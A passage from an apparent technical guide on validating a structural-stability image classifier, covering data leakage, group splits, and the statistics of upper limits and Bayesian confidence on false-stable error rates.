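A random split of images estimates accuracy on new pictures of structures already in the training data. A group split keeps all versions of one structure, or all cases from one source, on the same side of the split, so it estimates accuracy on new structures or new sources. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise developers to decide first what will be new when the model is in use. In one of their examples, 600 segments of brain recordings come from 30 people, so the sample size for a claim about new patients is 30.

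Repeating a random split with fresh shuffles does not test the network on new structures. The scores may agree closely and so look reliable, but they all estimate accuracy on structures that are also in the training set. Any reshuffling of Zhang and colleagues' images would still have put all 24 structures in both the training and test sets.

A random split suits some purposes. Suppose a scaffolding firm hires out 24 standard frames and wants a phone app to recognise them in photographs. The app will see new pictures of known frames, so a random split estimates how well it will do. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, makes the same distinction for models that predict the motion of a small drone. Randomly dividing short extracts from flight recordings can be a valid test of prediction within familiar flights, but it can mislead someone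 who needs predictions for a new flight. A random split can mislead an engineering office in the same way, because its next design is a new structure.

The group can also be larger than one structure. In *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, Han and Zhou (2026) predicted the efficiency of 23,620 solar cells selected from a public archive of 42,443 records. Many publications report several cells made with the same recipe, so 62.3% of the cells share their description with at least one other. Han and Zhou held out single cells, then whole recipes, whole publications and whole institutions. The average error of LightGBM, a widely used model, rose at each step, from 1.97 percentage points of efficiency to 2.41, 2.85 and 2.96. When they trained on early publications and tested on later ones, it reached 3.48.

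The split should match the classifier's intended use, which does not always require the most severe split. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict how soon programmers will delete a line of code. Splitting by project gave the lowest scores, but it measured how well a model transfers to unfamiliar projects, which was not the question at hand. An office that wants a classifier for its own drawings should hold out structures. A company that sells the classifier to many offices should hold out entire offices, because each new customer will have drawing habits that are absent from the training data.

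### How far scores fall

*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a model that detects physical leaks in pipes carrying air and water together, and that had a published accuracy of 100%. The data came from a 6-metre test loop run at different combinations of air and water speed, with a 30-second pressure recording for each combination and type of leak. The original researchers had tested the model on later readings from the same combinations it was trained on. When Suleiman and colleagues tested it the same way on their full set of 15 combinations, they measured an accuracy of 93.3%.

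They then held out each combination in turn, and the accuracy fell to 59.1%. It was 50.9% on the nine combinations in the original study. Guessing among the three classes (no leak, one leak, two leaks) would give about 33%. The model raised false alarms on 34.1% of the leak-free extracts and missed 10.2% of those with a leak.

Suleiman and colleagues had changed the model's inputs as well as the split, removing the air and water speeds. They tested all four combinations of old and new inputs and splits, and found that the split accounted for about 31 of the 34 percentage points lost. They also tried eight other types of model, and none exceeded 61.6% on unseen conditions, so the fault lay in the test rather than in one poor choice of model. On a separate set of sound recordings from a gas pipeline, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 33.7%, although that set had only four groups to hold out.

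The loss can be much smaller. In *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify cervical cells in pictures cut from larger microscope images. A random split puts pictures from the same microscope image in both the training and test sets, which a group split prevents. In one public dataset, average accuracy was 97.14% with a random split and 96.18% with a group split, so the random split understated the error rate by about a quarter. In another, accuracy fell from 90.48% to 78.40%.

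A group split also leaves fewer distinct source images to train on, so a lower score could reflect a less varied training set. To test this on the first dataset, Ghosh and colleagues kept the test cells, the number of training pictures and the number of microscope images they came from the same, and varied only whether the training set included relatives of the test cells. Including relatives raised accuracy by 1.73 percentage points. Using 43% more microscope images without relatives made no measurable difference. They did not separate the two causes for the second dataset, where the gap was 12 points.

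Leakage does not always produce a clear effect. Shulman replaced a quarter of a drone model's training data with extracts from the flights used to evaluate it. The error in predicted position one second ahead fell by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. But the 95% interval for the change ran from a reduction of 7.4 centimetres to an increase of 0.1 centimetres, so the result did not meet Shulman's preregistered criterion. Predictions half a second and two seconds ahead improved more clearly. The studies give no standard correction to subtract from a published score. The only way to find out how much a random split has raised a score is to retrain the model on a group split.

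A group split can also change which model ranks first. Han and Zhou split the solar-cell data repeatedly and ranked seven models on each split. Rankings from two random splits were usually similar, with a median correlation of 0.86 (1 means the same order). The median was −0.25 between a random split and one that held out whole institutions. Developers who choose a model by its score on a random split may therefore choose the wrong one, as the three networks that scored 100% also show.

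Ghosh and colleagues mapped the parts of each picture that influenced the network's answer. On average, 21.8% of the influence lay outside the cell, whether or not the network had trained on relatives of the test cells, so the heatmaps could not be used to detect such training. This weakens the evidence from the heatmap of Zhang and colleagues, which highlighted a hinged quadrilateral, because they took the picture from their original test set and the network had already trained on hundreds of images of that structure.

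### Steel channels and concrete walls

Structural engineers often train models on simulations, and random splits are especially misleading for simulated data. The person running the simulations picks a few values for each dimension and combines them, so every case has many near neighbours. Esteghamati and colleagues examined a published set of 3,512 simulations of thin steel channels with slotted webs. The models had to predict shear strength, which depended most on thickness and slot length, but the set contained only nine combinations of the two.

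The researchers used cross-validation, which divides the data into groups and, for each group, trains on all the others and tests on that one. They first chose the groups at random, then defined them by thickness and slot length. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, in the dataset's units of force.

| Model | Random groups | Whole combinations held out |
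|---|---|---|
| Random forest, standard settings | 11,927 | 27,240 |
| Random forest, tuned | 5,591 | 37,320 |
| Linear model, all inputs | 20,830 | 26,674 |
| Linear model, thickness and slot length only | 20,356 | 24,106 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of the training cases that end up in the same group. This works very well when the training set contains channels with the same thickness and slot length as the test case. Otherwise, the forest predicts the strength of channels with some other thickness. The simple linear model is a formula with four coefficients for the logarithm of strength. It follows the overall trend, so it does about equally well whether or not the training set includes that combination of thickness and slot length. The forests failed even on some combinations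 in the middle of the range, where an engineer might have expected interpolation to be safe.

Tuning let the forest consider all 14 inputs at every question instead of three, which halved its error on random groups but raised it by more than a third on unseen combinations. The tuned forest was the best of the four models on the random groups and the worst on the unseen combinations. A manufacturer that made channels only in those nine combinations could still prefer it, because its next channel would resemble hundreds in the training set. For anyone designing a channel with a new thickness, the linear model is better, although its error is large.

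Esteghamati and colleagues found another weakness in a set of 164 laboratory tests on reinforced concrete walls. They trained two random forests to predict drift capacity, the sideways movement that a wall can withstand. Both models used the wall's slenderness ratio. One also used the spacing of the reinforcement and the length of the strengthened edge, while the other used steel strength, the amount of sideways reinforcement and the vertical load. Both explained 85% of the variation in drift in the training set, but only 51% and 52% in the test set. The scores gave no reason to prefer either model, although the models relied on mostly different features of the wall.

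The explanations that engineers draw from such models can conflict. As the amount of sideways reinforcement increased, a random forest predicted less drift capacity, while another type of model predicted more. The researchers call this underspecification and warn that a test set with the same mix of cases as the training set cannot detect it.

The same could happen with structural drawings. If the unstable frames in a dataset tended to have more hinges than the stable ones, a network that measured the amount of red in each drawing could score as well as one that recognised hinged quadrilaterals. A group split would distinguish the two networks only if some of the new structures did not follow that pattern.

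### Leakage that matters little and leakage that matters a lot

Leakage is common. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, cites a continuing survey that had found 648 affected papers in 30 scientific fields by mid-2024. Some kinds of leakage do far more damage than others. Roth measured their effects on AUC by introducing one fault at a time into tests on 2,047 public datasets. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

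| Fault | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the inputs with averages that include the test data | 0.000 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing the best of ten model settings by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 |
| Training on copies of test cases, at 10% duplication | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Ignoring the order in time, in 14 datasets with real dates | 0.023 |
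| Ignoring groups, in one dataset | 0.01 |

The first fault made no difference, although textbooks warn against it most often. An average over 2,000 rows barely changes when it includes the test rows, and it contains no information about their labels. For a drawing classifier, adjusting the brightness of all images together before splitting them would probably do no harm either.

Steps that use the labels are more dangerous. Baygin and colleagues show this with 60 cases that have random labels, which no model can truly predict. When they chose the input variables using all 60 cases, the measured accuracy was 93.3%. When they used only the training cases in each round, it fell to 51.7%, about what guessing would give.

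Choosing a model by its test score inflates that score more when there are fewer cases. With only 50 rows, Roth found that choosing model settings on the test data raised AUC by 0.115 and choosing among random starting points raised it by 0.137. With 10,000 rows, the gain from choosing starting points had almost vanished, and most of the gain from choosing settings reflected real differences between the models. For a stability classifier, the cases to count are structures, so a test on ten structures is vulnerable to this inflation however many images it contains.

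Copies of test cases in the training data help some models more than others. In Roth's tests, an unrestricted decision tree, which can memorise individual rows, gained much more from them than simpler models that cannot. The proportion of copies is a poor guide to how much they inflate accuracy. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports exact repeats of training cases in the tests of several standard datasets. In PowerCons, 37% of the test cases were repeats, but a classifier was still 99.1% accurate on the rest. In Crop, only 16% were repeats, but accuracy was 99.2% on those and 72.2% on the rest.

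Roth's figures come from tables of numbers, so they do not apply directly to drawings. The low figure for groups is the least informative, because it comes from a single dataset and most public datasets no longer contain the columns that identify a person or source. The losses that Suleiman and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues measured are better evidence for a dataset like that of Zhang and colleagues, where every case is one of many versions of the same thing.

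### Making a group split

The first task is to decide what counts as one structure. Moving, turning, enlarging or reflecting a free-standing frame does not affect its stability, so all pictures related in these ways belong together. It is also sensible to group all frames with the same pattern of connections, so that a tall and a squat version of one truss stay on the same side of the split. If a program generates new frames by modifying old ones, each frame should stay with its ancestor. For example, attaching a joint to a stable frame by two new bars that are not in line always gives another stable frame, and a network trained on the original could classify the extended frame correctly by recognising most of it.

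Wider groups make the test stricter but leave fewer groups to split. Baygin and colleagues recommend keeping groups intact first and balancing the classes only as far as the groups allow. Zhang and colleagues' proportions would put 12 of their 24 structures in the training set and six in each of the other two sets. If three of the six test structures were unstable, misclassifying every image of one of those three would raise the false-stable rate by 33 percentage points. With so few structures, it is better to train 24 networks, each on 23 structures, and test each network on the one left out. Every structure then contributes to the result, and a network of 8,757 parameters is small enough to train 24 times.

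The developer should assign structures to the training, validation and test sets before making any scaled, turned or shifted copies. The reverse order caused the leakage in Zhang and colleagues' original test. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured the effect of a similar mistake in models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Developers often correct a shortage of one class by creating artificial cases with values between those of real ones. Doing this before the split raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 13.1 percentage points. The score rose because about 36% of the artificial training cases drew on customers in the test set. Giving the rarer class more weight before the split caused no such rise, because weighting creates no new cases.

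If a dataset already contains altered copies made by someone else, each copy has to be traced to its original. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of discarded computer hardware, placed each altered copy in the same group as its original, with an exception for very large groups. A random split would have left 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in training, while the group split left none. Large scans that are cut into tiles need the same care. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a set of inspection photographs of concrete and steel, used overlapping tiles but divided the data by annotation batch, so tiles from one photograph could not fall on both sides of the split.

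The next step is to search for near-duplicates that the records do not reveal, such as the same textbook frame redrawn by two people. This can make a large difference to the measured accuracy. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of product photographs collected from shops' websites, 60.5% of the test images under a random split had an exact duplicate in the training set. The model correctly identified 43.8% of these images and 28.7% of the rest.

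The usual tool for finding near-duplicates is a perceptual hash, a short code that is nearly the same for pictures that look alike. *E-Waste-Bench* used 64-bit codes and grouped pictures whose codes differed in at most six bits. For structural drawings, this method can fail in two ways. Rotating a picture by 40 degrees changes its code, so the search may miss a copy. Adding one small red circle changes the code very little, although it can turn a stable frame into a mechanism. Some developers delete near-duplicates instead of grouping them. *A Real-time Concrete Crack Detection and Segmentation Model Based on YOLOv11* (2025) describes a procedure that keeps only the earliest picture of each set. Applied to structural drawings, it would discard some of the most useful cases, pairs that look alike but have different labels. If the developer has the lists of joints and bars, a program can compare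 those directly and recognise the same frame at any angle.

This search supplements grouping but cannot replace it. Ghosh and colleagues found that merging near-duplicates after they had separated the microscope images changed accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. The first release of the water-monitoring data in *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) contained no repeated rows, but its readings came one or two seconds apart and neighbouring ones were almost identical. On the current release, a model scored 0.976 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a random split, but 0.341 when the test readings came later than the training readings.

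Developers can check for remaining leakage with a simple control, a program that finds the training picture most similar to each test picture and copies its label. If this program does nearly as well as the network, the test does not require any understanding of structures. Han and Zhou used a similar control on the solar-cell archive. Their lookup table predicted each device from its duplicates in the training set, and gave a fixed middle value for devices without duplicates. Under the test conditions of the best published model, the table's average error was 2.934 percentage points, compared with 2.936 for the model.

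All choices about the network, including its size, the number of epochs, the random starting point and the cut-off for "stable", then have to rely on the training and validation sets. The validation set must also consist of separate structures. In Zhang and colleagues' study it contained the same 24 structures as the training set, so they could not tell from a score of 100% on it whether the network was memorising. Suleiman and colleagues admit to a smaller version of this mistake. They held out whole flow conditions for the test but chose some settings on overlapping extracts from the remaining recordings. They estimate that the choice of settings changed accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points.

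Finally, the developer locks the test set. Ghosh and colleagues computed a digital fingerprint of each split and recorded it, together with their analysis programs, before training the first model in their main study. Anyone could later confirm that the test cases had not changed. The developer should also record every time someone runs a model on the test set. If the result leads to a change in the network, that set becomes validation data and the next estimate needs new structures.

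The office that will use the classifier should ask for these records, because its own reviewers may not think of leakage. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), all participants who implemented vision systems for vehicles had come across leakage in their work or studies. One described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random. The participants who designed or verified such systems said they had never seen a case of leakage.

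## Calculating what error rate the test results support

The error rate in use may be higher than the rate measured in a test on new structures, because a small test can turn up few errors by chance. Statisticians therefore calculate an upper limit, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the number of cases tested and errors found. An office can compare this limit with the false-stable rate it has decided to tolerate. In the earlier example, that rate was 0.05% for a sole check, 0.5% for a second check and 50% for a search filter.

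### What a test score estimates

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier's error rate as the probability that it misclassifies the next input, with each possible input weighted by how often users will submit it. Software engineers call this distribution of inputs the operational profile. The share of errors in a test estimates the error rate only if the test cases follow the same profile. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers normally collect balanced data, with every category well represented, so the data may not match real use.

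The US standards institute, NIST, advises evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they mean. According to Executive Gov's summary of the guidance, benchmark accuracy is the score on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. The 93.7% that Zhang and colleagues report is the exact benchmark accuracy on a particular set of 7,290 images, but it is uncertain as a prediction of how the network will do on other structures.

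Balanced classes are not a problem if the tester calculates the two error rates separately. The false-stable rate depends only on unstable structures, so the tester can include as many of them as the budget allows. In an office where 2% of designs are unstable, a false-stable rate of 0.05% amounts to one missed mechanism per 100,000 designs. To demonstrate that rate on ordinary designs, the tester would need about 300,000 of them with no missed mechanisms. A test on about 6,000 unstable structures, also with none missed, would support the same rate, provided that the mix of mechanisms matches what the office will encounter.

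The labels have to be correct too. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to make about six errors in 6,000 cases. Wrong labels can also hide a network's errors, which is worse because nobody sees them. For example, if the developer's program treats crossing bars as rigidly connected but the office's drawings show them passing each other, a network trained on the program's labels will repeat the mistake, and the test will count its wrong answers as right.

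The results also apply only to the version of the classifier that was tested. Retraining it, changing the cut-off for "stable" or shrinking the scans in a different way can each change the error rate, even if the product name stays the same.

### From zero errors to an upper limit

Suppose that a classifier has a false-stable rate of e and that the tester draws n unstable structures independently. The classifier gets each one right with probability 1 − e, so it gets all of them right with probability (1 − e)^n. The higher e is, the less likely a perfect result becomes. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of e at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

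(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A classifier with a higher error rate would have had less than one chance in 20 of passing without an error. When e is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, which gives the approximation

e ≈ 3/n.

For 100 cases, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation is 3%. For five cases, they are 45% and 60%, so small tests need the exact formula.

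| False-stable rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed, 95% confidence | Error-free cases needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Under the office's own limits, a network used as the second check must classify 598 unstable test structures without error, and one used as the sole check must classify 5,990. Five would be enough for the search filter.

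Each error in the test raises the upper limit on the error rate. In a large test of n cases, the limit is about 4.7/n with one error and 6.3/n with two. To rule out a rate of 1%, the tester needs 473 cases if the network misclassifies one and 628 if it misclassifies two. The tester should fix the number of cases in advance, since stopping as soon as the results look good makes the stated confidence too high.

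A test that allows no errors is also hard to pass. A network with a false-stable rate of 0.025%, half the limit for a network used as the sole check, would have only a 22% chance of classifying 5,990 cases without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A developer who expects occasional errors should plan a larger test that allows a few.

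### What ten structures support

If Zhang and colleagues' 7,290 new images were independent cases, the standard error of the accuracy would be √(0.937 × 0.063 / 7,290), or 0.28 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 93.1% to 94.3%. But the test covered only ten structures, so this interval is wrong for any claim about accuracy on other structures.

With structures as the unit, n is 10. If the network had classified all ten correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would have been 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Only five of the ten were unstable, so even with no errors on those, the upper limit on the false-stable rate would have been 45%.

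The network's actual score was not perfect, and how far it fell short depends on what counts as getting a structure right. A strict rule requires the network to classify all 729 images of a structure correctly. At least one structure failed by that rule, so the best possible score is nine out of ten, which gives an upper limit of 39% on the error rate. A more lenient rule requires the network to be right about most of a structure's images, so a structure fails only if 365 or more are wrong. The network misclassified about 459 images in all, enough for one structure to fail but not two. If one did fail and it was unstable, the network classified four of the five unstable structures correctly, and the upper limit on the false-stable rate is 66%.

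The lenient rule therefore gives an upper limit on the error rate for unstable structures of either 45% or 66%, depending on an error count that Zhang and colleagues did not publish. The lower limit is just under the 50% that the office could tolerate in a search filter, and the higher one is over it. Both are about a hundred times too high for a second check. Calculating either limit also requires assuming that the five unstable structures are a random sample of the mechanisms the office will meet, but the researchers chose and drew them.

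### Correlated cases and the effective sample size

Treating each structure as a single case can be too harsh. If the network's errors came from awkward angles and sizes that affect all structures alike, the many images would contain real information about how often it fails. Survey statisticians measure the effect of grouping with a number called the design effect. For groups of m cases each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

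The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if the network's results on images of the same structure are no more alike than its results on images of different structures, and 1 if it gets either all or none of each structure's images right. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent cases that would estimate the error rate equally well.

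Suppose that all 459 errors belong to one structure, so its error rate is 63% and the other nine have a rate of zero. The variance of these ten rates is 0.0357, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.063 × 0.937, or 0.0590. Dividing the first variance by the second gives a ρ of about 0.605. The design effect is then 1 + 728 × 0.605, or about 441, so the 7,290 images give about as much information about the error rate as 17 independent images would.

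| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size of 7,290 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,290 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 880 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 99 |
| 0.605 | 441 | 17 |
| 1 | 729 | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 cuts the effective sample size by almost nine-tenths. Drawing more pictures of the same structures hardly helps, because as m grows the effective size approaches the number of structures divided by ρ. At a ρ of 0.605, a million pictures of each of the ten structures would be equivalent to only about 17 independent images.

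If the developers publish the result for every image, an analyst can estimate the correlation ρ, for example with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that separates the difficulty of each item from the remaining chance variation. NIST tried such models on 22 large language models and three benchmarks and found they measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods. But with only ten structures, any estimate of ρ would be very rough, so the limits calculated from whole structures are safer.

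Correlation between test results can also make a perfect score weaker evidence of a low error rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models tests in which each result can depend on the one before. In the extreme case, a failure is always followed by another failure and a success by another success. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given use then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, and a longer test provides no more evidence because every later result repeats the first.

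Salako and Zhao then considered assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that their tests were positively correlated. As error-free results accumulated, the assessors' justified confidence rose, peaked and eventually fell towards zero, because a very long perfect run also becomes evidence that the tests are too easy or that the source of correct answers is faulty. A chance of negative correlation, in which failures tend to be followed by successes, made no noticeable difference. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assuming independence makes little difference in some cases but too much to ignore in others. The assumption clearly matters when the tests are 729 views of one structure.

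### Adding test sets and using one again

Testing a classifier on new structures provides information that more pictures of the same structures would not. Suppose a classifier identifies all five unstable structures in one test set and all 54 in a second, independently collected set. The combined result is 59 out of 59, which lowers the upper limit on the error rate for unstable structures from 45% to 5%.

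Pooling this way is valid if the classifier, cut-off and labelling rules were the same both times and both sets came from the population of interest. Otherwise the pooled rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a network misses none of 300 unstable frames generated by a program, but misses three of 30 scanned from paper drawings. The pooled rate is 0.9%, although the rate on scans is 10%. For an office that submits only scans, the relevant rate is 10%. If 20% of an office's unstable frames arrive as scans, the weighted rate is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2%.

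Zhao and colleagues apply the same weighting on a much finer scale. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate in each, and weight it by the probability that a user's input falls there. In their worked example, each input has just two coordinates, and they divide the space into 62,500 cells. A 256 by 256 colour image has almost 200,000 coordinates, so the method can't cover drawings in this direct form, and the researchers list scalability among its difficulties. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) develop the method with more attention to scalability in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, and test it on underwater and ground vehicles.

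The decision to pool test sets must not depend on their scores. A developer who runs three test sets and leaves out the worst does not have a valid upper limit on the error rate. Similar results on two small sets do not justify combining them either, since five structures from each of two sources could give identical results even if the true error rates were 1% and 30%.

Reusing a test set to try more networks weakens the evidence from a pass. A network with a false-stable rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 unstable structures without an error. If a developer tries 20 such networks, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep the overall chance to at most 5%, the developer can divide it among the 20 attempts. The test must then be long enough that each network has only a 0.25% chance of passing, which takes 597 unstable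 structures. In general, k attempts need about (3 + ln k)/e unstable structures, where e is the false-stable rate being tested for, so 20 attempts need about twice as many structures as one.

This correction works only if the developer learns nothing from each attempt except whether the network passed. A developer who sees which structures the network got wrong can add close copies of them to the training data and reach a perfect test score with hardly any improvement on other structures. No simple formula corrects for this, so the developer needs a new test set.

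A similar problem arises when a classifier fails its test and the developer repairs it and restarts the test count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a stricter procedure, published by Littlewood and Wright in 1997, in which the assessor keeps the failure on the record and assumes that the repair made no difference. In one example, the aim is a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. This takes 4,602 tests in total if none fails, 9,229 if one fails and 13,855 if two fail.

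Even this may be too optimistic for a neural network. Correcting one line of ordinary software leaves the other lines unchanged, but retraining can change every parameter, so the new version may misclassify structures that the old one classified correctly.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An upper limit at 95% confidence is not a 95% probability that the error rate lies below it. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible error rate seemed before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the results. If the prior treats all error rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the rate is below x after n correct answers and no errors is 1 − (1 − x)^(n+1). With this prior, the number of error-free cases needed for the sole check falls only from 5,990 to 5,989.

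An informative prior can make a large difference, but few assessors could defend a full prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the parts they can justify, such as "we are 90% sure that the false-stable rate is at most 0.01%". Many distributions fit that statement, so the assessor finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

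When the classifier has made no errors, the least favourable curve is simple. It puts the whole 90% at a rate of exactly 0.01%, the worst value in the good range. It puts the other 10% just above the limit that the assessor wants to rule out, where an unacceptable classifier has the best chance of passing. If a is the prior confidence, t the target rate and b the limit, the confidence after n error-free cases is

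a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n].

When the network is the sole check, b is 0.05%. With a at 90% and t at 0.01%, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after the network classifies 1,868 unstable structures without error, less than a third of the 5,990 that the ordinary formula requires. With a at 50%, the assessor needs 7,359, so a weak prior belief, read pessimistically, requires more testing than the ordinary formula does. With a at 95%, the assessor needs no test, which is a good reason to examine the basis for that belief.

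Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a pessimistic assumption about the prior raises the number of tests needed about tenfold. The assessor needs 4,602 tests under a prior in which all failure rates are equally likely. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that fits these three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 tests. The extra tests are needed because the assessor doesn't know the shape of the prior within each range. An office that meets 20 mechanisms a year would take a little over two years to meet the 46 future tasks.

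### Errors of unknown type

Salako and Muhammad found in their 2026 work on self-driving software that failure logs can make a classifier look too safe if they omit the type of each error. They gave each type of error its own unknown probability and compared an assessor who knew the type of every recorded error with one who knew only the total number of errors.

As long as the classifier makes no errors, the two assessors need the same number of cases, because there are no errors to sort by type. Their assessments diverge after a single error. Suppose the assessor who sorts errors considers it possible that the classifier is good and that its rare errors are nearly all false alarms. If a false-stable error then occurs, that possibility becomes very unlikely, and the error is more likely to have come from an unreliable classifier. In the strictest version of the analysis, the assessor's justified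 confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. An assessor who only counts errors does not detect this problem.

The assessor can regain confidence after an error if there is evidence that neither type of error can be rarer than some tiny value, but recovery can still be extremely slow. In one example, a single error followed about 900 billion correct classifications. The assessor who knew the error's type needed about 10 trillion more correct classifications to regain 95% confidence, while the assessor who knew only the total appeared to need about a thousandth as many. The example uses illustrative targets for vehicles, and no structural office will ever process so many designs, but an assessor there who knew only the total would also underestimate how many correct classifications are needed.

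For existing logs that don't record the type of each error, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible division of the errors and using the lowest value. Two unclassified errors, for example, could be two false alarms, two false-stable errors, or one of each. The method does not account for wrong labels. Its results apply only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings, so an office that retrains its classifier every spring cannot simply combine records from different years.

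### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

The number of test cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the error rate, which makes testing impractical for some systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in airliners. They calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

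If all error rates seemed equally likely before the test and the network then classifies five unstable structures correctly, the probability that it will also classify the next five unstable structures correctly is 6/11, or about 55%.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system, where engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. At the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less and less.

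Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a test of one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years, but they observe that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

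Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Expected testing time is the time per test divided by the failure rate per input, so these systems need far less testing. If inputs arrive once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls from a million years to 16 days. They add that testers must find out whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. They don't consider systems with infrequent inputs further because their paper is about software that controls aircraft in real time.

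An office may submit only 1,000 designs a year to a stability classifier, but testers can run far more cases than that because a small network classifies each one in a fraction of a second. For plane frames with known joints and bars, the rank test gives the correct label almost as fast. At a tenth of a second per case, a computer could generate, label and classify 30 million unstable frames in about five weeks. If the network made no errors on them, the upper limit on its false-stable rate for frames of that kind would be one in ten million.

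The other way to reduce the testing is to use prior evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini agree can help if it has a scientific foundation. One source is the development method's track record. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To be 90% confident before testing that a stability classifier meets the 0.01% target, an assessor would thus need eight earlier classifiers from the same process that had all met it. Showing this would take about 30,000 error-free cases for each earlier classifier.

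In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive testing feasible. They reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. But they warn that as the number of tests grows, other doubts dominate, such as whether the testing program and the source of correct answers can be trusted.

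The main doubt about the classifier is whether generated frames resemble the office's drawings. Real mechanisms are scarce. At 20 a year, the office would need about 300 years to collect the 5,990 needed if the classifier is the sole check, and a hundred similar offices together would need three years. Suppose a network passes a test on 30,000 generated mechanisms without an error, but 1% of the mechanisms in the office's designs are of kinds the generator never produces. The test puts no limit on the error rate for those kinds, so the overall false-stable rate could be as high as 1.01%. Testing another ten million generated frames could not bring that limit below 1%.

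## Testing on structures of other types, sizes and sources

A tester has to collect or build structures that differ from the training data, and record how they differ, to find out how a classifier handles mechanisms that the generator never produces.

### Distribution shift and underspecification

Accuracy often falls when some kinds of structure are more or less common in use than they were in training, a difference called distribution shift. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies on detecting damage from the vibrations of bridges, buildings and railways. The shifts it lists include changes in weather and traffic, missing sensors, differences between structures, and the gap between simulated and real measurements.

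A change in the mix of structures can raise a classifier's false-stable rate even if its accuracy on each type stays the same. Suppose a classifier misses 0.5% of unstable trusses but 20% of unstable frames that combine hinges with rigid joints. If trusses make up 95% of the unstable structures in a test and these frames make up the rest, the false-stable rate is 1.5%. In an office where each type makes up half, the rate is 10.3%, about seven times higher. This difference would remain even if the test were free of leakage and included thousands of structures.

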